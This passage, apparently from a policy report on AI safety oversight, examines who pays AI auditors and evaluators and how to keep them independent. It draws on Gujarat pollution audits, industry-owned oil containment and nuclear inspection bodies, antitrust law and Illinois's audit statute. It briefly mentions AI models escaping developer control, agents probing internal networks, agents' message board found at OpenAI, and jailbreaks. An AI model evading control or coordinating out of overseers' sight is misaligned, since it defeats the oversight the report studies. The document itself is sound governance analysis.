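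A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can check it by measuring at the same pipe with the same kind of equipment. In the trial, the second team typically did this ten days after the auditor. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the second team's is probably cheating or careless.

Nobody can measure the risk that an AI model will escape its developer's control in this way. Evaluators have to decide which tests matter, how hard to push the model and how much weight to give a worrying sentence in its reasoning, and competent people disagree about all three. Later events may not settle the disagreement. If one evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 20, both would expect a year to pass without one.

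A second team would also need the same access as the first, and the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards by the time the team arrives. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping a copy of the version the first team tested.

Parts of an AI audit could still get repeat checks similar to Gujarat's. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests, reread a sample of transcripts, or confirm that staff carried out a required review on the date in the records. This would catch invented results and much carelessness, but not a bad test that both teams trusted.

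An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy in AI and could do harm. There is no true value to compare results against, so the bonus would have to reward agreement with the second team. Evaluators would then have a reason to use the same methods as everyone else, and if those methods shared a flaw, evaluators could earn the bonus for a wrong result that both teams reached.

Checkers with nothing at stake would also be hard to find. Gujarat had engineering colleges that did not compete for the same audits, but most of the people who could check METR's work want access to the same developers or already have it. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that even in Gujarat, checkers might start colluding with auditors over a period longer than the trial's two years.

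### The developer pays: Accenture at Anthropic

The White House accord encouraged AI companies to work with outside auditors but left open who should pay them. "You need an ecosystem, you need a viable business model for this," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Anthropic decided to pay for its first embedded evaluator itself. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announces that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, though it need not all be spent on evaluating Anthropic.

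Anthropic justified direct payment by saying the work is important and urgent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In the long term, it thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic (2025)). If Faculty's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, they would make it harder for their Accenture colleagues to sell. In the formula, V would then be the value of the whole relationship, not just the evaluation fees.

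Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluation agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture plans to do the same work for other AI developers. Accenture could therefore become a shared provider, paid by several competing developers both as a partner and as an evaluator.

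In Accenture's favour, it is far larger than METR or Apollo and could survive the loss of any one AI developer. It also has many customers who use these models on its advice and would be furious to learn that it had hidden a danger, which raises L. And because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it has less reason to favour either than a consultant tied to one of them would. These points would be more convincing if Faculty's evaluators reported to someone who was not responsible for selling Claude.

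### What rules on independence can change

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reports three minimum conditions: AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

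Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Its joint group with Anthropic carries Anthropic's name and is hard to describe as insignificant, though Accenture could argue that its AI partnerships are a small part of its business. Judging by its stated policies, METR would pass all three conditions. Goodfire would have failed the first if it had accepted the takeover that OpenAI reportedly considered.

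AEF-1, the voluntary standard, bans fees that depend on an audit's result. This ban would have mattered in Gujarat, where plants could make payment conditional on the contents of a report. But it doesn't change q or V in the formula, because a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that contracts use standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since a 2002 law created it. Disclosure mainly helps readers judge how suspicious to be. The oversight body would do more, because an auditor who favoured a developer would be more likely to be exposed and would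 lose more if that happened.

The developer still chooses its auditor under all of these measures, as companies still did after the American reform of 2002. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

### Donors pay: METR and the value of access

Donors fund METR, so no developer can punish it by withholding a fee. The Straits Times reports that METR would use its own money for its work at Anthropic too.

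METR discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. These support METR's research and engineering as well as its evaluations. The amounts can be large for a non-profit, as they were in the Hugging Face investigation. METR could show how much it depends on such gifts by publishing their yearly value next to its cash income.

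Access to unreleased models and internal records is worth more to METR than free credits, and nobody sells it. Suppose, with invented figures, that donors give an evaluator $10 million a year because it has this access at four developers, and that they would give $2.5 million less for each developer that shut it out. The arithmetic would be the same as for the auditor with four paying clients, although no developer had ever paid the evaluator anything. The Hugging Face investigators, who took no fee, admitted to feeling this kind of pressure.

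Three of the evaluations METR published in 2025 avoid this problem. They cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR marks them as having no company involvement. Anyone could download these models, so the developers could not withdraw METR's access. But METR also could not see how the companies had trained the models or what they were using internally.

Evaluators funded by donors also face pressure. Some donors may own shares in AI companies, and others give because they fear AI and might be disappointed by a reassuring report. An evaluator with one dominant donor is in much the same position as an auditor with one client. Tech Policy Press, in an article proposing a different system, describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too scarce to support enough independent assessment.

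### Shares that evaluators own

An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it. If she holds $2 million worth and her report lowers their value by 5 per cent, she loses $100,000, whoever pays her salary. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove this incentive to report favourably, and neither would assigning them at random, unless the assignment excluded people who own shares in the developer.

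At a provider shared by competing developers, an evaluator who owns shares in Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic and harsh on OpenAI. Accountancy rules generally forbid members of an audit team to own shares in the client, but AI evaluators would need a wider rule that also covered the client's competitors. An evaluator with such shares could sell them or stop evaluating any of these companies. Selling can be difficult when a company is private, and stepping aside would remove an expert from a very small pool.

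The open letter's conditions, as reported by The Straits Times, apply to organisations and do not mention what their staff own. A fuller rule could require evaluators to declare their holdings to the provider, and the provider to publish how many people on each assessment had holdings.

### Investors and insurers

Investors have reason to want honest audits, because a hidden danger could destroy the value of what they buy. Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters whether investors are the ones paying. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

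An investor most wants the truth about a company before she invests. Afterwards, an unfavorable report lowers the value of her investment, so she may prefer the auditor to tell the company privately. Investors also can't lose more than they put in, however much the company harms other people.

An insurer is better placed in one respect, because it loses money from dangers even when nobody has told it about them. An auditor that works for an insurer is more likely to lose the client by hiding a problem than by reporting it. A piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, an American bill to have outside experts judge developers' safety frameworks, would create a market for independent checking that would eventually attract insurers.

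But an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. If it has insured a developer for $1 billion, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for research into the worst cases. The developer also chooses its insurer, and could pick the one whose auditors ask the fewest questions. Insurers would then have a reason to be lenient to win business, just as auditors do when developers hire them directly.

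Insurers may also exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to pay anyone to look for those risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about such exclusions, and to state in public contracts that leading developers need explicit cover.

### A pooled levy

The proposal closest to Gujarat's central pool comes from Tech Policy Press. Leading developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, set up with help from the Frontier Model Forum, and the fund would pay for the assessments.

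The cost should not be an obstacle. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid a hypothetical $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million a year, less than a sixth of what Anthropic expects to invest annually in its Accenture partnership.

Control is a harder problem because the Forum's members are developers. If they also decided which auditors the fund hired again, the auditors would in effect have a single client, as in the last row of the table, and an auditor whose findings angered the members could lose all its work. The same question arises when competitors jointly own a safety service, as some oil companies and nuclear operators do. In Gujarat, the plants did not control the money or the assignments. An AI fund would need trustees who did not work for the developers, and contributions that a company could not withhold after a bad report.

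The fund should also avoid relying on one auditor. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities. The fund could support several teams and sometimes pay two of them to answer the same question separately.

Random assignment would need some changes to work in AI. The trial could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do the same job. AI has far fewer providers, and they specialize, so a lottery might send a biology question to experts in AI scheming. The fund could instead draw lots among the two or three teams qualified for each subject, excluding any that already worked inside a close competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, as in financial auditing. A fixed term of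 two or three years would suit AI for the same reason. The developer could not dismiss the auditor during that time, but a longer term would also give the two more time to become friendly.

The hardest part may be persuading the companies that most need auditing to join. Gujarat's plants faced closure if they filed no audit, yet about three in ten still filed none in a given year. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. A developer that expected a bad audit could legally leave a voluntary fund, and the fund would lose its contribution.

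## Services that competitors own together: oil-well containment and nuclear inspection

Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico and American nuclear operators own the organisations that provide their shared safety services, so they control what they pay for, unlike AI developers under a pooled levy. The oil companies' organisation keeps equipment ready for emergencies, and the nuclear operators' organisation inspects plants to prevent them.

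### Equipment that its owners hope never to use

On 20 April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas, at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP did not cap the well until 15 July, partly because engineers had to design much of the equipment while the oil was flowing. *Managing Risk through Liability, Regulation, and Innovation*, a study of what followed, describes both industry and government as unprepared.

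On 21 July 2010, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell promised to have equipment ready for the next blowout. Each would contribute $250 million, according to a report quoted in Bud's Offshore Energy's *Marine Well Containment Company* (2010). BP announced in September that it would join and make its own containment equipment available, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to join industry's proposed marine well containment group* (2010). The companies formally created the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) in December.

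In a blowout, crews would lower containment equipment to the leaking well and pipe the oil up to ships that could store and unload it. The founders wanted a system that could handle 100,000 barrels a day in water 10,000 feet deep. ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* promised dedicated crews to maintain and inspect it. An interim version of the system was ready by February 2011.

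By the end of March 2011, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) had ten members with equal shares and votes, and had invested more than $1 billion, according to a presentation by its chief executive (Massey, 2011). If the members split that sum evenly, each paid more than $100 million, a tenth of what the system would have cost it alone. Equal votes also prevent the largest company from running the service for its own benefit.

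Non-members can buy access for one well at a time. Guillory (2010), written before MWCC existed, described a plan in which members' fees would reflect their contributions to developing the system and non-members would pay on a separate scale based on how much they drilled in the Gulf. Non-members buy access before drilling, so they help pay for standby capacity even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a service that charged only for blowouts would have no income in most years.

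The blog Bud's Offshore Energy predicted that a capability that would probably never be used would be hard to manage, and said realistic drills were critical. Equipment can rust and experienced staff can leave without anyone noticing until an emergency. The Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) runs drills and tests its equipment regularly at two bases on the coast, according to ExxonMobil.

### No containment, no permit

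The founders acted before any rule required them to, but regulation gave other companies a strong reason to sign up. In November 2010 the federal offshore regulator told operators applying for deepwater drilling permits to show that they had access to containment equipment, and those without access could not drill.

MWCC's service could satisfy this requirement for both members and non-members. According to The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership*, the regulator had approved four permits that cited MWCC's system by the time the company settled its membership. Non-members were a substantial market, since MWCC told Congress that its ten members had drilled about 70 per cent of the Gulf's deepwater wells between 2007 and 2009.

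The regulator required a containment capability but not a particular supplier, which left room for a competitor. A group of mostly smaller operators arranged to use equipment from Helix, a contractor that had worked on the Macondo spill. In February 2011, Noble Energy used this arrangement to get the first new permit of its kind after the government's drilling moratorium. The second service also gave the Gulf some protection against a fault in MWCC's equipment.

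Liability gives operators another reason to pay for containment. Under American law, the company responsible for a leaking well must pay the full cost of the clean-up. In 2010 the law capped its liability for most other damage at $75 million, but the cap did not protect a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP's total costs exceeded $60 billion. A company that expects to pay for all the damage has more reason to invest in containment than one that expects the cap to apply. *Managing Risk through Liability, Regulation, and Innovation* treats liability and regulation as important influences on the incentives to develop containment.

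The law also generally protects companies that help in a spill from liability for damage they cause while following the government's response plan, unless they are grossly negligent. Without this protection, MWCC's members might have hesitated to send their equipment to a competitor's blowout. The company responsible for the spill does not get the same protection, so it remains liable even if it calls MWCC.

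AI developers don't need a comparable permit to train a model, so they don't have to show beforehand that they could contain an escaped agent. They also have no equivalent of the Coast Guard and the Department of the Interior, which lead the response to a blowout while MWCC provides the equipment. A shared AI response team would have to agree in advance with each developer on who could order a system shut down.

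### Inspectors from other companies

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was also a response to an accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated recommended that the industry set its own safety standards and have independent evaluators check each plant. The utilities founded INPO that December, and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

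Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators. They watch people at work, examine maintenance and training, and question managers. An engineer who runs the same kind of equipment elsewhere can recognise a bad habit that someone without that experience might accept as normal, and can take good ideas back to their own plant.

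INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but other companies' leaders do. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings where INPO's president showed chief executives how each company had scored. A chief executive with a poor score had to sit among peers who knew that an accident at his plant could turn the public and the government against their plants too.

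Poor ratings can also cost operators money. American operators jointly own an insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Under a separate federal scheme, if the damage to the public from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million for each reactor an operator runs. A nuclear company therefore has a direct financial interest in the safety of other companies' plants. An AI developer has a weaker interest in its competitors' safety, because an accident at one of them might damage the whole industry but might also bring the developer new customers.

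Secrecy is the most disputed part of the arrangement. INPO argues that managers speak more openly when they know their words will not appear in a newspaper. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to obtain INPO reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. People who live near a nuclear plant therefore cannot find out its INPO score.

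### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants improved after INPO began work. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over a slightly longer period, average output rose from under 60 per cent of what the reactors could have produced to about 90 per cent. Plants with fewer breakdowns are usually safer, so this is reasonable evidence in INPO's favour.

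This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because all the plants joined INPO, so there was no comparison group. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Changes in the electricity business contributed too. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners were associated with an increase of about 10 per cent in reactors' operating performance.

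Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but the problems continued. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO took its complaints to the company's board only after the shutdown order, and the company's top executives left.

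INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the regulator had both inspected the plant while the corrosion was developing. Inspectors from similar plants bring useful experience, but they may share the industry's assumptions about which leaks are harmless.

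In 2011 the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It warned that INPO's approach would not transfer easily, because nuclear operators seldom compete for customers, while oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI developers do too. Anthropic is unlikely to let an OpenAI engineer spend two weeks watching its staff train a model, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors. It could still copy INPO's private ratings and meetings of chief executives, and an insurer owned jointly by the developers could base its premiums on those ratings.

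### Five developers and one response team

An emergency team is easier to share than an inspectorate because most clients need it only occasionally. Suppose five AI developers share a team that costs $20 million a year (the figures here are invented). Each pays $4 million instead of $20 million for its own team. In any month, each developer has a 10 per cent chance of needing help. The team can serve only one client a month, so if two developers need help in the same month, one has to manage without it.

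The five developers make an average of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 calls a month. If their needs are independent, the chance that at least one of them calls in a given month is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. The team serves one call in each month when this happens, so it serves an average of 0.41 calls a month and leaves 0.09 unserved. That is about one unserved call a year, which seems reasonable in exchange for saving $16 million per developer.

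Now suppose the developers always need help in the same month, because they all depend on the same faulty supplier. Each developer still has a 10 per cent chance of needing the team in any month, and the average is still 0.5 calls a month. But the calls come five at a time, in one month out of ten, and the team can answer only one of them. That leaves an average of 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 calls a month unanswered, or 80 per cent of the total.

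Actual risks would be a mixture of the two. If a common fault hit all five developers in one month out of 50, or about once in four years, and their needs in other months were independent as before, unserved calls would nearly double, from 0.09 to 0.17 a month (0.98 × 0.09 + 0.02 × 4).

The open internet connection in Irregular's test environment affected four developers, so a shared fault is a realistic possibility. The oil industry has had shared faults too. In early 2013 the offshore regulator warned that bolts in a General Electric connector could break. Many rigs used the connector on their blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, and operators had to stop work to replace the bolts. If several wells had failed before anyone noticed the problem, MWCC would have received several calls at once.

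### The price of a reserve

The developers could pay for more teams. The table shows how much difference each extra team would make if it also cost $20 million a year and served one client a month.

| Teams | Yearly cost per developer | Unserved calls a month, independent needs | Unserved calls a month, all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4m | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 2 | $8m | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| 3 | $12m | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
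| 5 | $20m | 0 | 0 |

If the developers need help independently of one another, a second team removes about nine-tenths of the unserved calls, and a third would be a waste of money. But if a common fault affects them all, each extra team helps only one more developer, so they would need five teams to be sure of getting help. Sharing would then save nothing, because each developer would pay $20 million, the same as for a team of its own.

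A part-time reserve might be cheaper. For example, the developers could pay a large security company a retainer to keep trained people available. If the retainer cost $5 million a year, each developer would pay an extra $1 million. But the reservists would need regular practice with each developer's systems, and the security company would have to promise not to send them to another customer during the same emergency. The developers could also lend each other engineers, unless an emergency affected all of them at once.

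Priority rules cost much less, but they only determine who goes without help. Serving developers in the order they call rewards whoever notices a problem first, or whoever calls before checking that it is real. Serving the highest bidder would favour the richest company over the one with the most dangerous incident. Sending the team where it can prevent the most harm to the public is the best rule in principle, but each developer would have to reveal details of its emergency and would be tempted to exaggerate. Someone who works for none of the five developers should make that decision, using criteria all five agreed to beforehand.

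The figures for the common fault may be too pessimistic, because one repair can sometimes help everyone. If the fault is in a supplier's network, the team could work at the supplier and disconnect all five clients at once. Each developer would still have to find out what its own models had done and who had been harmed. The team could plan for this by reserving a few people for the common cause while each developer's own staff handled the local damage.

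### What AI developers share now

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a jointly owned safety service. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. It shares information rather than people or equipment.

All the member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three categories of information:

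- weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's models or tamper with them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including evaluations, safeguards and incident planning. If OpenAI tells Google about a new jailbreak, Google may use the warning to protect Gemini or train it to resist the attack. The list doesn't cover uses with no safety or security purpose.

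According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and have used shared information to develop guidance and test data on biological and hacking risks. The Forum says this has made members' models and systems more secure, but gives no figures that would let an outsider check. A contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so readers cannot tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces it.

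Members also seem to have used the Forum to protect their businesses. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have shared information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a better model's answers without permission. The companies describe this as a security risk because the copies may lack safeguards. But US officials estimate that it also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so the companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against it.

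The Forum could also carry early warnings about misbehaving agents. It recommends voluntary sharing of near-misses and other warning signs too minor for a formal report to the government. This channel already existed when OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, but OpenAI does not say in its public account whether it used the channel.

None of the Forum's members has announced a joint response team. According to the Forum's brief, incident response is led mainly by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff, with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists and security contractors where necessary. The Forum advises developers to write and test their plans and get to know these outsiders before an emergency. If several developers had the same security contractor on call, they would face the same problem as the five developers above, perhaps without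 knowing it.

In November 2026, ten AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to give early warnings, shut down systems when things go wrong and develop "collective responses to emerging threats". The declaration does not set up a team, and BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

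Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a more formal joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but the Authority's enforcement powers remain unclear.

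李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account in Chinese, that the companies were considering METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, she would advise the body that decided whether METR and its competitors qualified as auditors. 李 also reports worries that the new body could make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open models, to enter the market.

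### Why competition law applies

That worry is partly legal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may cooperate on many things, but they may not agree to raise prices, produce less or divide up customers. AI developers that share a safety provider could break the law if they used it to coordinate their products or to keep others out.

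In 2014 the two federal competition agencies announced that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing attack methods and weaknesses in AI systems. It describes discussions about release dates, investment in training, what AI models can do and how fast to improve them as riskier, because companies normally compete on these.

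Competitors can also coordinate through a common supplier without talking to one another. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had used the same pricing software. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the hotels allegedly knew their competitors were also giving the software private data on prices and occupancy, and largely followed its recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

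A safety provider such as METR holds non-public information from several competitors, but it doesn't tell them what to charge. The legal risk would come from passing one client's information to another. If a response team told Google that it was busy with OpenAI for the next month, Google might guess that OpenAI's next model would be late and postpone its own. An information barrier therefore helps keep a provider's clients within the law and protects their secrets.

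Agreements to slow development carry much more legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, a group of AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accept that AI may be dangerous but allege that the companies illegally agreed to hold back their products. The case could eventually help clarify when safety cooperation becomes a restraint on competition.

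The agencies have given companies little recent help in finding that line. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that an older law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

The developers disagree about how much protection they need. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for safety cooperation, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together without one (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant established companies protecting themselves from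 new competitors.

Most of the competition experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that a professional society of engineers could not ban competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers could not rely on good intentions alone if they agreed to limit what they sell.

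### Safeguards for a joint service

The Forum's main safeguard is its narrow agreement, which is limited to three categories of information and nine permitted uses. The Forum also says it built legal and technical systems to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. Mondaq recommends that companies in any AI safety collaboration set similar limits by defining the project narrowly, exchanging as little commercially sensitive information as possible and continuing to make their own decisions.

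A response team could follow the same advice by employing its own staff instead of borrowing them from members. It could report the technical cause of an incident to the other developers but leave out the affected company's name, release plans and customers. If a developer asked for help when the team was busy, the team could say it had no one free without saying why.

Companies outside the group need access too, because a small developer that could not use the only good response team would be at a disadvantage and might sue. In 1912, the Supreme Court ordered railway companies that jointly controlled the terminals and bridges at St Louis to let competitors use them on reasonable terms. MWCC's contracts for single wells give non-members access, and also protect the public from blowouts at those companies' wells. An AI response team could sell cover for single incidents on published terms,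 but companies that could buy it after an accident would have little reason to pay for standby capacity. MWCC avoids this problem because operators need cover before they can drill.

The companies could reduce the remaining uncertainty by asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed project. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's competition division, has said that any leading AI laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable letter would not prevent customers from suing, but Mondaq expects that courts might find agency guidance persuasive.

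A fault shared by all five clients would be the hardest test of these safeguards. A response team might conclude that all five should stop training for two weeks. That could well be the safest advice, but if five competitors stopped on the same day after hearing from a company they owned, they would look as if they had agreed to limit production. The team could instead send each client the evidence and let it decide whether to stop. One might then carry on training, and the others could not lawfully agree to make it stop.

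## Audits required by law and testing by public institutes

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic invited the outsiders who investigated their incidents in 2026 and could have refused them. A developer covered by the Illinois law can turn down a particular auditor but will have to hire another.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois went further by adding a yearly independent audit.

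### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing operations used for later fine-tuning count toward the first threshold, and affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the second. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

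Each of these developers must publish a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The plan must describe how the company recognises a dangerous model, what safeguards it uses, how it responds to incidents and how it controls models that only its own staff use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty also begins in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

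The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements, which include following its own plan. The law lists the subjects a plan must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. Suppose one developer promises to stop, within an hour, any agent that probes its internal network, and another promises to "consider appropriate action". An auditor could easily catch the first developer breaking its promise but could hardly ever catch the second. Compulsory audits therefore give developers a reason to write vaguer plans. The auditor can counter this incentive a little, because the report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power.

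The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law doesn't expressly give her a right to interview employees or test models, so she may have to negotiate for both.

Its whistleblower protection has a similar gap. A developer may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to the auditor. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer might hesitate to talk to an auditor without it.

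### Independence, publication and fines

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". If it means only ownership, an auditor could sell the same developer other services, which would let Accenture audit Anthropic while helping other companies adopt Claude. The Act also lets the auditor work for the developer's competitors, earn most of its income from one client and keep that client indefinitely. The auditor must report its staff's conflicts of interest and how it manages them.

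Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act gives them no clear right to the full version, although it exempts any full copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

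METR's embedded team at Anthropic may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. The Illinois law gives auditors no such right, and a developer could keep them quiet through the confidentiality rules it has the power to impose. But developers cannot end their duty under the Illinois law, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements and breaking the company's own plan. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues also give $1 million as the lowest price for an audit with moderate assurance, so a first fine might cost no more than the audit. Bad publicity and the higher fines for repeat violations probably deter companies more.

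The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless or false report, and it does not require anyone to approve the auditor beforehand. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models, but the developer first judges whether it does.

Illinois could have assigned auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, instead of letting developers choose the auditors they pay. The law already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, and the state could have collected audit fees in the same way.

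### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. McNerney's office describes one of them, SB 813, as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The law expressly lets developers choose not to have an assessment.

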